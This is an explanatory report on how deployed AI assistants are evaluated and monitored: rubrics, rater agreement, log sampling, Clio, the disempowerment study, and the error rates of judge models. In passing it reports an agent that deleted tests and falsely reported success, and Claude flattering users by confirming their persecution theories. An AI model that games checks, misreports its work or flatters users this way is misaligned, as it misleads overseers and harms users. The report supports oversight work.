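Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer passes a conversation. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

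Suppose two reviewers grade 100 conversations. They agree on 90, passing 85 and failing 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each failing 5 that the other passed.

- Observed agreement: (85 + 5) / 100 = 0.90
- Chance agreement: each passes 90 percent, so 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- Kappa: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The reviewers agreed 90 percent of the time, but their kappa was below 0.5, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Of the 15 conversations that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only five, which is a poor result if the purpose is to find bad conversations. Kappa can also change a lot in small samples. It would have been 0.59 if the reviewers had agreed to fail two of the ten disputed conversations, one that only the first reviewer failed and one that only the second failed.

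In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two experts judged whether counselling replies in 100 dialogues were harmful. The model agreed with the experts on 78 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the comparison, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

After measuring agreement, the reviewers discuss the disputed cases, rewrite whatever caused the disagreement and grade a new batch. A first version for the invented assistant might look like this.

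| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the request | Ignores a stated fact, such as a pay cut, that suggests the request may not help the person | Mentions in general terms that other support exists | Asks about the fact, or explains what support it might open up |
| Steps that are hard to undo | Explains how to take the step but leaves out the main risk | Mentions the risk vaguely, or only at the end | Explains the risk, and how long reversal takes, before the procedure |
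| Privacy and choice | Won't help unless the person gives details it doesn't need | Asks for more than it needs, but accepts a refusal | Asks only for what it needs, and still helps someone who declines |
| Limits and handover | Gives a firm answer where the rules or facts leave the matter open | Admits doubt but offers no next step | Explains what it can't settle and who can |

The reply to the man who wanted to close his claim scores 0 for purpose because the assistant ignored his pay cut, and 0 for hard-to-undo steps because it didn't mention that reopening a claim takes six weeks. It scores 2 for privacy because the assistant asked him no questions, and the last item doesn't apply. The agency should keep these grades separate, because in a total the assistant's discretion would partly offset the loss of the man's flat. Separate grades also make the rubric harder to game, because an assistant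 that questioned everyone about their finances would score well for purpose but badly for privacy.

Two reviewers might disagree about a woman whose pay has also fallen but who is closing her claim because she is moving in with her partner. One gives the assistant 0 for not asking about her pay, and the other thinks her reason had nothing to do with money. The agency could then limit the purpose item to people who give money as a reason for ending a claim.

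### OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations

OpenAI followed much the same process on a far larger scale before its October 2025 update. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on AI. For each, OpenAI defined the possible harms, began to measure them, had outside experts review the definitions, changed the model and the product, and measured again. Its rubrics, which it calls taxonomies, describe the features of a sensitive conversation and the ideal and undesired responses. On emotional reliance, for example, OpenAI looks for signs that a user is attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships with people.

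More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part over several months. Some wrote ideal responses to difficult prompts, some rated responses from different models, and others commented on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses and agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable.

The 75 percent figure is raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.50 if each clinician had approved half of the responses and about 0.22 if each had approved 80 percent. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair".

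| Area | Fall in non-compliant responses in live use (against the August version of GPT-5) | Fall in undesired responses, graded by clinicians (against GPT-4o) | Compliance in automated tests (August version of GPT-5, then the update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

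The clinicians' figures are lower, but they compare the update with an older model, so they don't show that the clinicians judged more strictly. The figures for live use are estimates based on very rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and warns that small differences in method can change such numbers a lot.

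OpenAI made all these measurements itself, and most of them show how closely the model follows OpenAI's own taxonomies. The clinicians' grading is the best evidence that the responses also improved by standards other than OpenAI's. None of the figures measure whether people in distress fared better afterwards.

### Whose standard applies

A quarter of the clinicians' verdicts in OpenAI's review conflicted, and better wording might not have reconciled them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health prompts. They first trained together for 90 minutes, and they used a detailed rubric with eight five-point scales. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. This measure is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects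 real differences between the responses, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, though their figures show slightly more disagreement about responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The psychiatrists agreed most about ADHD. With three raters, the study can't show how common such disagreement is, and the researchers present their results as proof that it exists.

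Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist was applying a consistent standard. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C wanted responses to allow for cultural differences and to be explicit about the limits of AI. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, because they didn't remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was content if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Expert A graded 4, and averaging those grades gives a 3, which reflects neither expert's view.

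Other panels have agreed much more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who graded chatbots' handling of suicide risk with a structured rubric reached a reliability of about 0.77. Their grades were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant", which leave less room for interpretation than a five-point scale for empathy. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), people who were not clinicians reached substantial agreement on responses to psychosis, using criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists helped write. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that graders agree more when the questions are narrower. Agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, because people can apply a bad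 rule consistently.

A practical response is to separate facts from policy. Two yes-or-no questions could replace the boundaries scale: did the chatbot say it was an AI, and did it suggest professional help? Experts A and C would presumably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about whether the chatbot needed to say it was an AI, but someone with the authority to set policy could then decide that openly instead of leaving it to an average of the experts' scores.

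The public can help experts decide what counts as sensible. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early method of collecting principles from the public through an online deliberation platform and training a language model to follow them. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. They largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. OpenAI has also released CoVal, a set of rubrics that members of the public helped create, but warns that a different population, or a different way of combining answers, would produce different rubrics. Asking its own claimants would be much more useful to the invented agency than a worldwide survey.

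Consultation also helps guard against paternalism. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but they think users and communities should choose what flourishing means for them. They distinguish guidance a person has consented to from goals someone else has set for them, and they favour many centres of oversight over one. Relying on choice is attractive, but the benefits case shows a difficulty. If the assistant had offered the man "just the form" or "a fuller check", he might well have picked the form, because he didn't know there was anything to check for.

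A published specification such as the Model Spec can serve as a common standard, but people and models still have to interpret it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three language models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. One flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, while the others flagged about 36 percent. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several graders beyond what chance would produce, was 0.42. The researchers checked cases of disagreement and attributed most of them to different readings of the principles rather than mistakes. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points to another weakness, that the Model Spec and the released models change on separate schedules, and outsiders don't know which version OpenAI used to train a given model.

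The invented agency would probably need all of these. Its experienced advisers know what happens to people who close a claim too early, so they should judge which replies are risky. Claimants know better how many questions they would put up with. The official responsible for benefits policy has to weigh the risk of a bad reply against the burden of extra questions. Publishing the rubric would let advisers and claimants challenge the official's decision.

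### Whether a fixed rubric is too rigid

A rubric is a list of instructions, so it is open to Smith's objection that no list covers everything that matters. A reviewer could give a disastrous conversation full marks on all four items. Rubrics can also make the system more rigid. If the agency rewarded high scores on the purpose item, its engineers might have the assistant mention unclaimed support in every reply, until people stopped reading that part.

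The usual reply is that people can revise a rubric when a case surprises them. Shankar and colleagues found that people do this whether or not they plan to. They need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their minds about the criteria, a pattern the researchers call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. This suggests that people can't write a complete rubric before seeing what the system does.

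OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* sets out a plan to keep adding test cases from real use that the Model Spec does not yet fully address. OpenAI announced a larger revision to its standards in May 2026, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A question can look harmless by itself but alarming after earlier signs of distress, so a rubric that grades each message separately could miss the problem. OpenAI therefore worked with clinicians to update its policies and training to cover warning signs that build up over a conversation. It reports that safe responses improved by 50 percent in its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

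Revising criteria also has risks. Two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. It is hard to tell from the change alone whether they were making a sensible correction or lowering the standard to fit what the model could do. Revisions also make it harder to compare results over time, as OpenAI acknowledges about its taxonomies. The agency could guard against both problems by recording the reason for each change and grading the same set of old conversations under the previous and revised criteria.

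A reviewer who only fills in the rubric's four items will tend to miss failures the agency doesn't already know about. The agency could therefore ask reviewers to read each conversation before they look at the rubric, and to write a sentence on whether the person was better off for having asked. When that sentence conflicts with the grades, the conversation would go to whoever maintains the rubric.

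## Collecting evidence from live use

The invented agency now has a rubric, but its reviewers can grade perhaps 1,000 of the assistant's 100,000 daily conversations. What they find depends largely on which 1,000 they read. Some of the most important evidence, such as whether the man kept his flat, isn't in the conversations.

### What logs record

A chat assistant's log holds what the person typed and what the assistant replied, which is enough to grade the man's conversation but not to explain it. To find out why the assistant ignored his pay cut, an engineer also needs the model version, the agency's instructions to it, and any rulebook passages the software looked up for it. If the log lacks the version number, nobody can later tell whether an update caused the fault.

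For an agent, the most useful log entries are the *tool calls*, the requests a model makes to other software, such as to search a database or delete a file. The agent's closing message is only its own account of what it did. Chang's hypothetical coding agent reported success after deleting the tests, and a record of its deletions would have shown that the report was false. Engineers should keep that record where the agent can't edit it, because the agent might otherwise delete it too.

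A single request often passes through several organisations' computers, and each organisation keeps its own log. Rao and colleagues list this fragmentation as a barrier to monitoring. If the agency's website, the rulebook search and the model don't all label the request with the same identifier, it may be impossible to reconstruct the exchange afterwards. Logs also miss use outside the official system, such as when staff put work questions to a chatbot on their personal accounts.

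### Random samples and flagged cases

Software can pick out conversations for review because they contain a word such as "eviction" or the user gave a thumbs-down. This saves a lot of reading, but it finds only the problems somebody has thought to look for. A flag for inaccuracy or abuse would have missed the man's conversation. Counts of flagged cases also don't reliably show how common a problem is. Complaints may double because the assistant got worse or because the agency made the complaint button bigger.

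A random sample avoids both problems, because every conversation has the same chance of selection. But finding rare failures this way takes a lot of reading. If one conversation in 2,000 goes the way the man's did, a random sample of 200 has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one. Reviewers would have to read about 6,000 to have a 95 percent chance.

A compromise is to sample the riskier conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose software sorts one day's conversations into 5,000 that mention debt, eviction or ending a claim, and 95,000 others. Reviewers read 500 randomly chosen conversations from each group and call a reply bad if it scores 0 on any rubric item.

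| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Bad replies found | Each reviewed one stands for | Estimated bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5,000 | 500 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Other | 95,000 | 500 | 5 | 190 | 950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 45 | | 1,350 |

The reviewers found 45 bad replies in 1,000 conversations, 40 of them in the risky group. That rate of 4.5 percent is far too high for the assistant as a whole, because half the sample came from the risky group, which makes up only 5 percent of all conversations. To correct it, the agency divides the number of bad replies in each group by the chance that a conversation in that group was picked. For risky conversations the chance was 500 in 5,000, so the 40 bad replies give an estimate of 400. For the others it was 500 in 95,000, so the 5 bad replies give an estimate of 950. The estimated overall rate is 1,350 in 100,000, or 1.35 percent.

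This estimate is unbiased only if every conversation had some chance of being selected and the agency knows that chance. If reviewers had read only the risky group, no correction could have accounted for the 950 bad replies outside it, which make up 70 percent of the total.

The method's weakness is that the figure of 950 is based on five conversations, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 300 to 2,200. A plain random sample of 1,000 would measure the overall rate slightly better (with a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points, against 0.43), but it would contain only about four bad replies from the risky group instead of 40. An engineer trying to repair the assistant's advice on eviction needs those 40 examples. Both estimates also include the reviewers' mistakes, which need a separate correction.

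### Complaints, overrides and outcomes

Complaints can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had imagined, and they may arrive weeks after the conversation, when the person knows how things turned out. They are much less useful for measuring how often failures happen. A participant in one of NIST's workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Others don't complain because it takes too long or they don't know they can.

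An *override* is a change to a system's output by a person with the authority to make it. Suppose the agency's human advisers also use the assistant to draft letters, which they edit before sending. Each edit is a judgment by someone who knows the rules and can see the case, and the draft and corrected letter together form a ready-made example for the rubric.

An unedited letter is harder to interpret, because the adviser may have agreed with it or not read it properly. If the share of edited letters falls from 8 to 2 percent, the assistant may have improved, or the advisers may have grown complacent. The agency could check by planting mistakes in a few drafts, counting how many the advisers catch, and stopping any letters with missed mistakes before they go out. It should also have someone review a sample of the edits, because advisers sometimes change things that were right.

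Following up outcomes gets closest to what the agency cares about, but it is slow. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that information about the right answer is often delayed, costly or unavailable after release. The agency has an advantage because it keeps the claims records. It could compare how often people reopen a claim within three months when they closed it after talking to the assistant and when they closed it by phone with a human adviser. A difference would be suggestive, though people who phone may have different problems to begin with.

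Even this would miss the man if he moved to his sister's and never learned about the extra support. In the records, his claim would look like any other permanently closed claim. To find cases like his, the agency would have to phone a random sample of people who had closed their claims and check what they had been entitled to. A call costs far more than reading a transcript, so the agency might manage only a few dozen a month.

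### Clio

Reviewing conversations by hand also means that strangers read about other people's debts and illnesses. In December 2024, Anthropic described a tool that analyses far more conversations than people could read, without showing them to its analysts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. **Extraction.** Clio records several features of each conversation, which the paper calls facets. Software can count some directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a language model writes a short answer to a question, such as what task the user wanted done, and has instructions to leave out private details.
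2. **Clustering.** Clio converts the answers into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups answers whose numbers are close together. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. **Summaries.** A language model looks at examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
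4. **Privacy audit.** A model checks the descriptions and removes every group whose description still contains private information. This includes anything that could identify a small organisation or community, such as a village of 100 people.
5. **Exploration.** Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones, and analysts browse them on a map.

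To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages on known topics. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. To test privacy, they ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. They don't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because methods such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA (2026)* examines how an attacker might extract private information from this kind of output.

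Clio is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations, a day's work for the invented assistant, at $48.81.

The 94 percent figure shows that Clio can sort artificial conversations by topic, but real ones are probably less tidy. Whether Clio could help find poor judgment depends on the question asked in the first step. If the agency asked what task each person wanted done, the man's conversation would be lost in a large group about closing housing claims. If it asked what each person had mentioned that the reply didn't deal with, the 50 conversations a day like his might form their own group. With a minimum group size of 50, Clio would discard that group if the clustering misplaced even one conversation, so the agency would do better to analyse a week of conversations at a time.

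Clio has succeeded most clearly at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a network producing spam, and Anthropic banned the network. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections.

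Another use was to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers, programs that flag harmful conversations. The researchers had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each group with how often the classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements pointed to mistakes by the classifiers. They had flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

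For this sort of safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic would struggle to ban spammers without these exceptions, but they make users' privacy depend on its internal rules as well as on Clio's design.

Tamkin and colleagues advise treating Clio's results as leads to investigate. The model that writes the descriptions can miss sarcasm or invent details, and grouping hides rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. The results also can't prove that a problem is absent or show what people do after a conversation.

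Researchers have since moved from mapping the topics of conversations to studying how assistants and users behave in them. Huang and colleagues analysed the values that Claude expresses in conversation, and McCain and colleagues looked at how people use it for support and companionship. Phang and colleagues studied emotional use of ChatGPT in a similar way and added a randomised trial, which can show effects on people that researchers can't see in conversation logs. The most ambitious study of this kind is an attempt to measure how often an assistant undermines its users' judgment.

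### The disempowerment study

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, press them into putting economic needs above the ecology they care about, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't reflect their views.

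A conversation seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. They rated each type on a scale from none to severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. They also rated four "amplifying factors", such as emotional attachment to the assistant, which aren't harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely.

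A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated those. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| Measure | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
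| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Factor: vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Factor: attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Factor: reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Factor: authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up around 40 percent of use. Because the risk varied so much by topic, an average over all conversations is a poor measure of the risk to someone asking for advice about a marriage.

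Most reality distortion came from flattery rather than invention. Claude agreed with users' theories about being watched or persecuted, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users then developed those theories further. In the action cases, Claude often wrote complete messages for people to send to partners or relatives, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. The users usually asked for this help and rarely pushed back.

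The study also looked for signs of actual harm, such as someone regretting a message that Claude had written. It found signs of distorted action in 0.018 percent of conversations and of distorted belief in 0.048 percent, and none of distorted value judgment. These are probably underestimates, because a case counted only if the person returned to the same conversation and said something revealing. The count would miss someone who regretted a message a month later or never realised that a belief was false.

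The rates depend heavily on the model that did the rating. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones on 50 conversations, using all seven scales, it gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. Fifty conversations are too few to show how often it wrongly calls an ordinary conversation severe. If that happened once in 2,000 conversations, false alarms would account for nearly two-thirds of the severe reality distortion cases. In a separate test, the screening model erred in the other direction, throwing out about 12 percent of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe on some scale. Sharma and colleagues say that the study gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

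The scales for value judgment and action also describe the user's behavior more than the assistant's. A user who hands over every moral decision scores as severe, though the researchers acknowledge that deferring to someone isn't always harmful. An overseer who wanted to correct the assistant would need to grade its replies separately.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps these rated conversations longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but continued gradually over several months.

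The trend is hard to interpret because people who rate conversations are not a random sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about broken code. If a better model prevents 300 of those complaints, the same 50 conversations rise from 5 to 7.1 percent of the ratings. The researchers raise this possibility, and also suggest that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They ruled out a shift towards riskier topics as the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those topics.

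### What approval ratings are evidence of

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this was true of all three types. The ratings can't show that users would have preferred these replies to more careful ones, because nobody offered them the choice. But if users had thought these conversations were bad, they should have rated them lower.

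The pattern changed when there were signs that people had acted on the advice. Approval was below average when someone had sent a message and regretted it. It was also below average for distorted value judgments, but that result deserves little weight because the researchers had found no clear examples to test the classifier on. People who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave above-average ratings.

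A thumbs up is evidence that a person liked a conversation at the time. This is useful for detecting some failures, such as a tone that people find rude or an answer that misses the question. But flattery can earn a thumbs up even though it is a failure, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a reward model that predicts which response people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The replies it chose were about as disempowering as the full set. So it didn't favour disempowerment as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to prevent it.

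The invented agency should keep its ratings, which could help it choose conversations for review, as long as it included some highly rated ones, such as the man's. It could also ask people for a second rating six weeks later, when they know more about the consequences. The second rating would still be unreliable for anyone who still believed something false, so for them the agency would need evidence that doesn't depend on their opinion, such as its claims records.

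### What developers and deployers cannot see

The company that built the assistant's underlying model would see little of this evidence. It might receive the text of each request, but it couldn't see the agency's claims records or the letters that advisers had corrected. Rao and colleagues cite a transparency review that found developers don't know how customers use their models unless the customers monitor that use and report it. Anthropic's published Clio results leave out its business customers, although Anthropic does run Clio on some of their traffic for safety investigations.

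The agency, by contrast, can see what happens to claimants, but not how the developer trained the model or, in some cases, when the model changed. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An agency that sees only the assistant's replies could measure how often it ignored a pay cut without learning why.

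Sharing logs would help, but they often contain personal data that an organisation can't legally pass on without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because the time and details of a conversation can identify the person. Developers also promise some business customers not to keep or analyse their conversations. The agency's claimants would be right to insist on these protections. The agency could instead rewrite a failed conversation with invented details, check that the assistant still fails, and send the developer that version.

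In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to connect information about where organisations use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. This would make it easier to trace harm to its cause, since each party holds only part of the evidence, but it would also create a larger store of sensitive information that needs protection.

*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, may send no information back to their developers. Users can retrain them for new purposes, including illegal ones, and workshop participants told NIST that many organisations don't watch for this. Such a model would still appeal to the invented agency, because claimants' conversations could stay on its own servers and the model would change only when the agency changed it. But the developer would learn about the man's housing claim only if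 someone at the agency told them or filed a report in a public incident database.

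## Judging the evidence with models and people

The invented agency could use a *judge model*, an AI model that grades another system's output against a rubric, for the 99,000 daily conversations its reviewers have no time to read. A judge model can grade every conversation, but when bad conversations are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. The people who check the judge also make mistakes, sometimes because they rely on it.

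### How a judge model grades a conversation

To grade the man's conversation, the agency's software would send the judge the whole transcript, the passages of the benefit rules the assistant had looked up, and one rubric item with its descriptions of a 0, a 1 and a 2. It would also ask for a grade and a one-sentence reason in a fixed format. For the purpose item, a good judge would return a 0 and mention the ignored pay cut. The software would then repeat the process for the other three items and store the grades.

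Grading one criterion at a time makes each verdict easier to check. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, the judge receives the clinical context, the response and one criterion, and returns true or false with a short rationale. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) applies the same method to whole consultations between a model and a simulated patient.

A judge can also compare several replies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), the judge sees eight conversations about the same patient scenario, each with a different model playing the doctor, and scores and ranks them. The researchers hide the models' names and shuffle the order. Comparison suits a developer choosing between versions, but in live use there is normally only one reply to grade.

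### How accurate judges are

Researchers often report how closely a model judge agrees with people, but high agreement is easy to reach when most conversations are fine, just as it is between two human reviewers. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests models that explain discharge instructions to simulated hospital patients. Its judge agreed with physicians about the quality of conversations roughly as well as the physicians agreed with each other. But nearly everyone gave most conversations a 4 or a 5, and the raters couldn't reliably rank one conversation above another, as an overseer needs to do to find the worst ones.

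The judge's *sensitivity* (the share of bad conversations it flags) and *specificity* (the share of good ones it passes) are more informative.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured how many real faults an automatic quality check caught in their company's food-ordering agent. People read the transcripts and recorded the problems. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the check did not mark any of the conversations as failed.

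The judge model inside this check had detected far more than that, writing 125 notes about suspected bugs over 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described trouble with the customer's cart or with order confirmation. But its rubric only had categories for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The filing didn't affect the result, because engineers had built the final check to fail a conversation only when the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded rule, and had never connected it to the judge's scores.

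This is a company's small study of its own product, using computer-generated conversations, so "one in five" is a poor guide to how much judges miss in general. The study is more useful as a warning about rubrics and how judges are set up. The faults that judges missed also tended to depend on more than one message. In one test, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that scores only the tone of the last reply will miss the fault.

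Judges can also be too lenient or too strict. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65 percent of the three best small judge models' errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which has judges look for human rights violations in models' responses, three of four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, one of them by as much as twenty to one. The fourth raised false alarms more often. The judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) agreed with people 88.3 percent of the time but was overly strict, often marking answers down for giving more detail than the official one. The direction of the error varies so much that the agency would have to measure it for its own judge and rubric.

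*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews research on *position bias*, a preference for a response because of its place in the order, and *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Judges may also prefer longer responses. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested this by giving judges that handle both images and text a response and a wordier version with the same meaning. It found that length swayed them more than order did.

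Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes work that separates self-preference from real quality by using tasks with checkable answers. It also describes work in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave similarly. The agency should therefore avoid using the model behind its assistant as the judge.

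### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose the judge looks only for serious failures, meaning replies that could lead someone to lose support they are entitled to, and that 100 of the day's 100,000 conversations contain one. (The earlier estimate of 1,350 bad replies included any reply with a 0 on the rubric.) Suppose also that the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent.

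| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad conversations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 conversations the judge flags, or 8.3 percent, are actually bad. The judge wrongly flags just 1 percent of the good conversations, but there are 999 times as many good ones as bad.

This judge is still very useful as a filter. Reviewers who read 1,000 flagged conversations would find about 83 bad ones on average, compared with one if they read 1,000 random conversations. But its estimate of the failure rate is very inaccurate, at 1.089 percent when the true rate is 0.1 percent.

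Real judges may do worse. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent for a judge deciding whether items from different peer reviews were similar, which is an easier question than whether a benefits claimant got good advice. At those rates, fewer than 3 percent of the flags in the invented case would be right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when one item in 1,000 is bad, about half of a judge's flags are false even if it wrongly flags only one good item in 1,000.

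If the agency knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the total. The observed rate of flags is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for judge models:

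true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented assistant, that is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, or 100 bad conversations in 100,000.

The estimate is accurate only if the agency knows the judge's specificity almost exactly. Suppose the agency believes it is 99 percent, but it is really 98.9 percent. The judge then raises about 1,099 false alarms instead of 999, the observed rate rises to 1.189 percent, and the formula gives 0.00189 / 0.89 = 0.00212, or 212 bad conversations. The estimate has roughly doubled, although the assistant is no worse. If the specificity is really 99.1 percent, the formula gives an estimate of minus 12 bad conversations.

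Reviewers would have to check the judge on about 38,000 good conversations to estimate its specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point. The peer-review judge's specificity of 96.8 percent comes from 94 cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent. Because of this kind of uncertainty, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval with the corrected figure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate if a check never flags anything, as happened with the ordering agent.

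Error rates measured on one set of conversations may also not apply to another. A judge that the agency tested on questions about housing might do worse on questions about disability benefits, or after an update changed the assistant's style.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* has a model judge grade everything and people grade a small random sample. It then uses the difference between their grades on the sample to correct the judge's total, which avoids estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately.

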